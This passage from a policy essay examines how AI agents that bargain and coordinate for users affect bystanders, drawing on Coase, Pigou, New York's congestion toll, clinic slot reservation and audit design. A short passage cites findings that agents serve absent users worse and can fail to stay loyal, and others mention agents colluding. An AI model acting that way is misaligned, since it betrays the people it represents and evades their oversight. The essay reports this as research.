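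Only eight of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site ever corrected their agent by revising an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many probably never checked. A correction changes what the agent says in future debates but leaves similar mistakes in past ones.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how people feel about being represented. The researchers asked 746 Americans to help divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. Each person tried three methods, on different topics and in random order.

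| Method | Average satisfaction (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| The person debates with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| An agent interviews the person, then debates for them | 6.9 |
| A single AI interviews the person and decides alone | 6.1 |

On this scale, agents closed about half the gap between the single AI and taking part in person, and on a longer satisfaction questionnaire they closed 68% of the gap. People rated being represented by an agent about as fair as speaking for themselves. But these participants had just been interviewed and could see what their agents did, so the results may not apply to someone who never hears about a debate.

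Giving everyone an agent doesn't give everyone equal influence. In almost 6,000 budget debates between agents representing simulated people, Anthis and colleagues measured influence by how close the final budget came to what each person wanted. Agents had more influence when instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact figures. Speaking later also helped. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence of the five models tested, and those based on Mistral Large had the least. A protocol could limit message length and rotate the speaking order, but it couldn't easily remove the differences between models.

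An absent person may also get worse service. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) cites findings that agents serve their users less well when dealing with other agents, and that they can fail to stay loyal.

None of these experiments gave an agent to the bystanders of a traffic or market protocol. *Choose Your Agent* comes closer, because 243 people bargained in groups of three and a deal between two players could change the third's options. But all the players had access to AI help. A version in which only some third players had an agent could show whether representation reduces their losses.

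### Could agents bargain over the harm?

A representative could also negotiate a price for the harm. This idea builds on the economist Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). If a factory's smoke harms its neighbours, the neighbours can pay the factory to stop, or the factory can pay them to put up with the smoke. Coase concluded that bargaining leads to the most valuable use of resources whichever side has the legal right, but only "if the pricing system is assumed to work without cost". The law also has to settle who holds each right before anyone can trade it.

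To bargain, someone usually has to find everyone affected, agree on a price with them and make sure they all keep to the deal. Economists call the costs of this work transaction costs. For hundreds of residents and thousands of vans, they would be far larger than the benefit of most deals.

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier argues that AI agents could remove most of these costs. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one example, the agent of a family whose child has asthma sets a high price for diesel trucks to enter the street. Each truck's agent compares the price with the cost of a detour. A neighbour in labour who needs the fastest route to hospital would travel free. Prices could distinguish trivial harms from serious ones, which a ban would not. In another example, the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition almost instantly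 and name a single price for a factory's extra pollution.

Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, similarly propose giving each writer or artist an agent that could negotiate access, credit and payment. Copyright owners and AI companies had made about 280 licensing deals by April 2026, many involving large publishers, but individual creators risk being left out. Jurcys and Fenwick expect these agents to bring problems of their own, including collusion, and want institutions to supervise them.

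### An efficient deal that leaves the outsider poorer

Suppose a fleet of vans could save $60 a week by driving past a resident's house at night instead of taking the main road, and the resident would pay up to $100 a week to avoid the noise. The main road is the efficient route because the quiet is worth more than the saving. The table shows how each side fares compared with before the fleet arrived.

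| Invented case | Route | Resident | Fleet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet has the right to use the street, bargaining is too costly | Street | −$100 | +$60 | −$40 |
| Fleet has the right, resident's agent pays it $80 to stay away | Main road | −$80 | +$80 | $0 |
| Resident has the right to quiet | Main road | $0 | $0 | $0 |

When agents are cheap, the first case becomes the second. The vans take the efficient route, and the resident is $20 better off than with the noise, but pays $80 a week for quiet that used to be free. If the resident had the right to quiet, the vans would take the same route and the resident would pay nothing.

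Krier accepts that the initial rights determine who ends up richer, and proposes starting from existing law and leaving changes to democratic politics. That is reasonable for noise and smoke, which courts have dealt with for centuries. Existing law gives less guidance on a cancelled appointment or two seconds of green light, so whoever writes the protocol may decide who holds those rights first.

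Low transaction costs could also make threats profitable. If the fleet has the right to use any street, its agents could ask every household in the city to pay to keep the vans away, even on streets the vans had no reason to use. Today the effort of collecting the payments would discourage this.

The outcome also depends on wealth. If the resident can spare only $40 a week and the fleet saves $60 by driving past the house, the vans will keep driving past. An economist who measures value by what people will pay would call this efficient, although a richer neighbour who slept just as badly could have bought quiet. Krier suggests giving everyone an equal vote on some community matters instead of using prices, but someone would still have to decide which matters those are.

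### Hold-outs and unequal agents

Bargaining can also fail when many people have to agree. Suppose five residents each have a right to quiet and would accept $20 a week for the noise, while the fleet would now save $150. A deal could benefit everyone, since the harm adds up to $100. But if one resident demands $80, the fleet would have to pay at least $160, which is more than it would save, so it would refuse the deal.

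Krier proposes that the residents bargain as a group. Each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns the entries into a single offer at a common price. Krier claims that exaggerating wouldn't raise anyone's payment, but that depends on how the software sets the price. If it uses the highest entry, a resident who enters $28 instead of $20 raises everyone's payment to $28. The fleet would still accept, because five payments of $28 come to $140. To remove the incentive to exaggerate, the price would have to come from somewhere else, such as a fixed offer from the fleet that each resident can accept or refuse.

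The essay also suggests that people who repeatedly demand very high prices could pay a fee based on the price they claim. With a 10% fee, a resident who demanded $80 would pay $8 a week. This would discourage bluffing, but it would also charge a family whose child really is ill enough to justify the price.

People with better agents would get better deals. In the bargain with one resident, any payment between $60 and $100 leaves both sides better off than the noise does, so a weak agent might agree to pay $95 where a strong one would pay $65. In Anthropic's marketplace experiment, people with weaker agents got worse prices and didn't seem to notice. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* also reports that self-interested agents performed poorly when the parties were in unequal positions.

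Krier expects good agents to become cheap, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. The comparison has a weakness, because an opponent's better agent can cost you money, while someone else's better phone doesn't make yours worse. For people who can't afford an agent, Krier proposes free basic ones, similar to public defenders, or vouchers. Support would be most generous for matters such as healthcare and democratic decisions, not parking disputes. But many of the losses that coordinating agents cause, such as 20 seconds lost at a junction, are closer to parking disputes and become serious only when they add up.

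A free agent that everyone shares could also make the same mistake for everyone. Hadfield and Koh explain that errors by people's buying agents don't distort market prices if each buyer has little effect on the price and the errors are independent and average to zero. If a city gave all its residents the same agent and it undervalued sleep by a fifth, the errors wouldn't cancel, and residents of every street would sell their quiet too cheaply. Letting residents choose among several suppliers would reduce that risk, but some would then have weaker agents than others.

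## Can charges, access guarantees and audits protect people without a seat?

Charges, access guarantees and audits don't require outsiders to take part. Someone who never hears about a delivery company's plans can't object to them or send an agent to bargain, but a charge on each van could still make the company count its vans' noise as a cost. A clinic can hold appointments for patients without agents, and an audit can check whether those patients wait longer than before.

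Road charges have by far the best evidence. New York's toll made traffic in the tolled area 11% faster and also sped up many trips outside it. But the toll applies to ordinary drivers, not to coordinating agents, and a charge compensates the people harmed only if the money reaches them. Agents and firms can easily avoid access guarantees and audits unless someone can tell who is behind each request.

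### A charge equal to the harm

The economist Arthur Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare*, which first appeared in 1920, studied cases in which one person does paid work for another and incidentally harms a third. Examples include a factory that spoils a residential district and an estate whose rabbits overrun the neighbour's land. Pigou pointed out that the two people who made the contract can't solve the problem by changing its terms, because the injured person isn't part of it. The same goes for two agents that reach a deal through a protocol. Pigou's remedy was a tax, which economists now set by this rule:

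charge = harm that one more use does to everyone else

The harm is the amount at the level of use that is best for everyone together. Suppose 1,500 drivers go into a town each morning. The ring road always takes 30 minutes, while the time on the bridge depends on traffic:

bridge time in minutes = 10 + cars / 50

Without a charge, drivers keep choosing the bridge until 1,000 cars are on it and it is no quicker than the ring road. Everyone's trip then takes 30 minutes. Total travel time is lowest with 500 cars on the bridge, which then takes 20 minutes. One more car would delay each of those 500 by a fiftieth of a minute, or ten minutes in total. If everyone values a minute at 20 cents, the right charge is $2.

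| Invented case | Cars on the bridge | Cost to each bridge driver | Cost to each ring-road driver | City's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 1,000 | $6.00 | $6.00 | $0 |
| $2 charge, city keeps the money | 500 | $6.00 | $6.00 | $1,000 |
| $2 charge, all drivers share the money | 500 | $5.33 | $5.33 | $0 |

The charge saves $1,000 worth of time a day, but the drivers gain nothing until they get the revenue. If the ring road slowed as it filled, they would all be worse off until then. A private owner of this bridge would also charge $2, because that price brings in the most money. A company that ran a junction's booking protocol could therefore charge an efficient price and keep all the revenue.

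According to McDonald (2013), Pigou used a two-road example too, but for a different and mistaken argument about taxing certain industries. The example became the starting point for studying traffic jams only in the 1950s.

A fleet should pay less per car than an individual driver if it already avoids delaying its own cars. Suppose 200 of the 500 cars on the bridge belong to one operator. If the operator adds one more car, it delays other people by six minutes in total, so the operator should pay $1.20 for that car.

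Charging each car separately can also miss harm that cars cause together. In the earlier traffic-light example, the signal changed its timing if at least two cars used the longer route, and the club sent three. If any one of them had not gone, the signal would still have changed. Removing one car at a time from the calculation would therefore show no car to be responsible for the change, so the charge would have to apply to the club's whole plan.

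### Who gets the money?

Suppose a fleet saves $150 a week by driving past a house at night, and the noise costs the resident $100 a week. If the city charges the fleet $100 a week, the fleet still comes out $50 ahead, so the vans keep coming. This is efficient, because the saving is bigger than the harm. But the money goes to the city rather than the resident, who still can't sleep.

CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 10 Market successes and failures* shows the same problem with banana plantations whose pesticide harms fishermen. A tax of $105 a ton cuts production from 80,000 tons to the efficient 38,000. The fishermen benefit from the cut but still bear the pollution from the remaining production, while the government collects about $4 million. If the plantations had to compensate the fishermen instead, production would fall by the same amount and the fishermen would recover their whole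 loss.

Compensation can change how victims behave. A pedestrian paid 20 cents for every minute of waiting could make money by crossing the road repeatedly. *Depletable externalities and Pigouvian taxation* argues that whether efficiency requires compensation depends on whether victims can control their exposure at no cost. A fixed payment to everyone in the neighbourhood gives nobody a reason to seek out the harm, but it overpays some people and underpays others.

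In theory, a toll with the right refunds can leave every group of drivers better off. Jalota, Solovey and colleagues (2021), in *When Efficiency meets Equity in Congestion Pricing and Revenue Refunding Schemes*, prove this for a model in which people differ in income, destination and how much they value their time. Everyone pays the same toll for the same road. Each person's refund depends on their group but not on their route, so the toll still gives them a reason to avoid busy roads.

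The proof assumes that the planner knows each group's income, destination and value of time, so Jalota and colleagues describe their results as the limit of what is possible with perfect information. The model also covers only people who travel on the roads, so a pedestrian or a resident would need a separate share of the revenue.

### What New York's toll did

Since January 2025, most passenger cars entering Manhattan south of 60th Street at busy times have paid $9 a day. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025) estimates that speeds in the tolled zone rose by 11%. Speeds also rose outside it, especially on roads drivers often use to reach the zone.

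Most of the benefit to drivers came from untolled trips, which each became only slightly faster but far outnumbered the tolled ones. In an earlier version of the study, Cook and colleagues estimated drivers' total gain to be at least $14.3 million a week, before counting any benefit from spending the toll revenue.

The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the toll, spends the money on public transport. MTA's *ICYMI* (2026) reports 11% fewer vehicles in the zone and more than $550 million in net revenue in the first year. The agency and its partners also committed $125 million to measures to limit side effects, such as cleaner refrigeration units for trucks at a wholesale food market. In Vital City's *Congestion Pricing, One Year In*, a modeller whose work helped shape the toll's legislation had expected at least $60 million a month after expenses, but the MTA was struggling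 to raise $50 million.

A driver who switches to the subway benefits from that spending. Someone who still has to drive gets a faster trip but no refund. Drivers on low incomes can get half off after their first ten trips in a month, so twenty peak-time trips cost them $135 instead of $180.

### How companies could avoid a charge

Companies can pass a charge on to their customers. Some New York businesses recovered part of the toll by adding surcharges to deliveries in the congestion-pricing zone. Companies can also try to qualify for a cheaper category. Ride-hailing cars pay $1.50 a trip instead of $9 a day. *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument that the per-trip fee is too low, because a taxi trip probably adds as much congestion as a private car trip. A robotaxi company that paid per trip might also pay nothing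 for driving empty between customers.

A charge should target the behavior that causes the harm. CORE Econ points out that a tax on a harmful pesticide gives banana growers a reason to switch to an alternative, if they have one, while a tax on bananas does not. A clinic would likewise do better to charge for slots that agents hold and don't use than for every booking, which would burden ordinary patients. Agents could respond by spreading their spare slots over many accounts, so the clinic would also need to know which accounts belonged together.

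Automated cars make more detailed charges possible. Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues (2021), in *Incentivizing Efficient Equilibria in Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy*, designed prices for a driverless ride service that offers passengers slower routes at a discount. They asked 21 people 40 questions each to learn their preferences, then had them choose routes in five simulated road networks. In two of the networks, the prices roughly halved everyone's average travel time, compared with the best result when every car takes its quickest route. But in the network with the shortest roads, most people chose to walk instead of paying for a ride, which the model hadn't predicted.

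The experiment assumes that whoever sets the prices wants to help everyone. A company that wanted more customers could use the same knowledge to make driving alone less attractive. A charge on only automated cars also lets human drivers fill the road space it clears, which is how fully altruistic cars can make traffic slower.

### Reserving places for people without agents

A clinic can protect patients without agents more directly by reserving some appointments for them, though some of those appointments may go unused. Suppose that between three and seven of these patients want an appointment each day, with each number equally likely, and that agents take every appointment the clinic doesn't reserve.

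| Slots reserved | Used on an average day | Idle on an average day | People without agents turned away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

If the clinic reserves seven slots for patients without agents, it turns none of them away, but the seventh slot is idle four days out of five. The clinic could release unused slots to everyone the evening before. If it released them much earlier, agents would take them before slower patients had called, and few people could come if it waited until the morning.

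The bigger difficulty is keeping agents out of the reserved places. Chan and colleagues propose "agent channels", which would keep agents' requests apart from other traffic. A service could then shut out agents during an emergency without shutting out people. To attract agents, the service could give their channel faster responses and higher request limits. But those advantages would widen the gap between people with and without agents unless each group had its own share of the places.

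Agents may prefer a separate channel while ordinary websites are hard for them to use, but they will have less reason to as they get better at using those sites. Chan and colleagues think the puzzles that websites use to detect bots are unreliable. They suggest watching for visitors who act faster than people can, but an agent can slow down. A telephone line isn't a complete solution either, because agents can make calls. Limiting each person to one booking, however they make it, removes the need to detect agents. This stops hoarding, but an agent can still get its user the best slot.

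### The right to stay offline

Some governments already require shops or public bodies to serve people who don't use digital tools. A New York City law in force since November 2020 requires most shops and restaurants to accept cash and prohibits them from charging cash customers more. In Brussels, a 2024 ordinance requires public bodies to offer service in person, by telephone and by post alongside their online services.

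Neither rule was written for AI agents. A patient who can reach a receptionist at a counter may still find that agents have taken every appointment. To make its offline channel worth using, a service would have to reserve some capacity for it as well as provide a telephone number.

Like the ban on charging cash customers more, a rule could require shops to offer website customers the same price they offer shopping agents. In the invented kettle market, that rule would save unaided customers $10 each if 60 of the 100 customers compared prices. If only 20 did, the shop would charge everyone $40, and the rule would save unaided customers nothing. Shops could also get around the rule by giving agents free delivery, coupons or a slightly different model of kettle.

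Opening a protocol to everyone on equal terms helps people who can and want to use an agent, but it may not restore what they had before. In the traffic-light example, car 0 could follow the club, and its trip still took about twice as long as it had before the club formed.

### What a sound audit compares

An audit should compare how outsiders fare when agents coordinate with how they fare when the same agents act separately. A city could switch coordination on and off at randomly chosen junctions or in randomly chosen weeks. It should also measure waiting times before any agents arrive, because it can't collect that data later. Each test has to last long enough for people and software to adjust. Agents that have learned to cooperate may keep cooperating after their instructions change, and a one-day test would be misleading where signals change their timing overnight.

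The audit should report each group separately. Suppose coordination at a junction saves four seconds for each of 900 drivers but makes each of 100 pedestrians wait 20 seconds longer. The average wait falls by 1.6 seconds, which hides the pedestrians' longer wait.

Research on New York's toll shows how to do much of this. In the first two months, average speeds in the zone rose from 8.2 to 9.7 miles an hour (about 18%). But traffic in most other cities also moved faster that winter. Cook and colleagues therefore used combined data from Philadelphia, Boston, Chicago, Atlanta and Baltimore to estimate what speeds would have been without the toll, and attributed a 15% increase to the toll. Their later estimate is the 11% given above.

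They also looked for people who were worse off. Trips into the zone became 8% to 9% faster from neighbourhoods at every income level. But speeds on roads within the Bronx fell by 2.5% in those first two months, a loss that a citywide average would have hidden.

A before-and-after comparison can mislead when something else changes at the same time. Chikish, Colman and colleagues (2026), in *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time*, found that the fire department had told ambulance crews to use the nearest hospital at around the time the congestion toll began. They compared areas on either side of the toll zone's boundary to separate the toll's effect from that of the order. Someone auditing a new booking protocol would face the same problem if the clinic hired another doctor in the month the protocol started.

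Who chooses the evidence also matters, because an operator that publishes only the most favourable result can mislead people without reporting anything false. The MTA's anniversary announcement cited a Cornell University finding that fine-particle pollution in the zone had fallen by 22%. But the NYC Health Department's *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling* (2026) found that pollution had stayed the same or fallen slightly, and Cook and colleagues found little effect on air quality.

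### Why private data gets in the way

Cook and colleagues could measure traffic across the whole region because they had data from Google Maps. Five of the eight authors were affiliated with Google Research. Earlier analyses, which covered only some of the city's roads, sometimes disagreed about whether the toll had made trips faster or slower.

Unlike Google, which didn't run the toll, a fleet operator or shopping platform would hold the data on its own conduct. Only the operator knows which requests its agents made, what they offered one another and when they were coordinating, and only the operator can switch the coordination off. An auditor needs access to those records and the power to order a test. Otherwise, the operator can choose the weeks, streets and measures that make it look best.

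The operator's records don't cover everything either. A patient who finds no free slot and gives up never appears in the booking data. The clinic would have to survey patients or count failed searches, and a city would need its own sensors to measure pedestrians' waits.

Detailed records create a privacy problem. Psarou and colleagues call for tools to monitor and regulate how automated cars choose routes, but warn that central coordination can expose travellers' destinations. An independent body could hold the records and publish only group results. Chan and colleagues say that checking an agent's full history without exposing private information is still an unsolved problem.

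Paying for an independent certificate doesn't guarantee an independent check. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking. One study found that websites it certified were less trustworthy than those it didn't. A regulator could reduce this risk by choosing the auditors itself and requiring them to publish their methods.

### Finding out who is responsible

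An injured outsider also needs to know whose agent caused the harm. Chan and colleagues want agents linked to their owners, much as number plates link cars to theirs. A trusted intermediary could keep the owner's name private and reveal it only for a good reason, such as a court case. Each running copy of an agent could also have its own ID, linked to any other agents it created to do parts of the job.

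People can get around such a system by stealing IDs or running agents on their own computers, where no company monitors them. Linking every action to a name would discourage whistleblowers and others with good reasons to stay anonymous. A driving-test office could reasonably require an ID to book a test but not to read its website.

Knowing who owns an agent doesn't settle who has to pay. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The passenger was a customer and had a screenshot of the conversation, but a learner driver who never saw a cancelled test slot because an agent took it has no contract with the agent's owner and no record of the loss.

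Liability is even harder to assign when many people cause a harm together. Each owner in the traffic-light club could truthfully say that the signal would have changed without their car. A law could make the members share the cost, or make the company that organised the club pay. Each loss of 20 seconds is also too small to take to court, so a regulator would have to add up the losses and collect on everyone's behalf.

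Undoing a transaction is sometimes better than compensating people for it. Chan and colleagues propose rollbacks, which cancel or reverse what an agent has done. A clinic could return a wrongly taken slot to the pool if it acted before the appointment. Rollbacks can't give back a morning spent waiting, and they may make companies less careful, because someone else bears the cost of fixing mistakes. One answer is to have agents' users pay for insurance and cover part of each loss themselves.

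### Do agent protocols provide for third parties?

The basic designs of the main protocols for shopping agents, including Agent2Agent and the Agent Payments Protocol, give roles only to participants, such as the buyer, the buyer's agent, the merchant and the companies that handle payment. A resident who hears the delivery vans or a patient who loses an appointment has no role in any of them.

The signed mandates in the payments protocol could still help an investigator because they record what a buyer authorised, though not whom the purchase affected.

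Chan and colleagues propose a separate system for people and agents to report harm. When they wrote, several organisations collected reports about AI, but none of those systems committed a government or company to respond. A reporting system would also need protection against large numbers of false reports, which agents can easily write.

Developers could add protection for outsiders without replacing the protocols. Agent2Agent supports extensions, and the payments protocol can run as an extension. Another extension could require agents to attach to each deal an estimate of how much it would delay other people. Agents would have an incentive to underestimate the delay, so a city would need to check the estimates against its own measurements and refuse requests from operators that repeatedly got them wrong.
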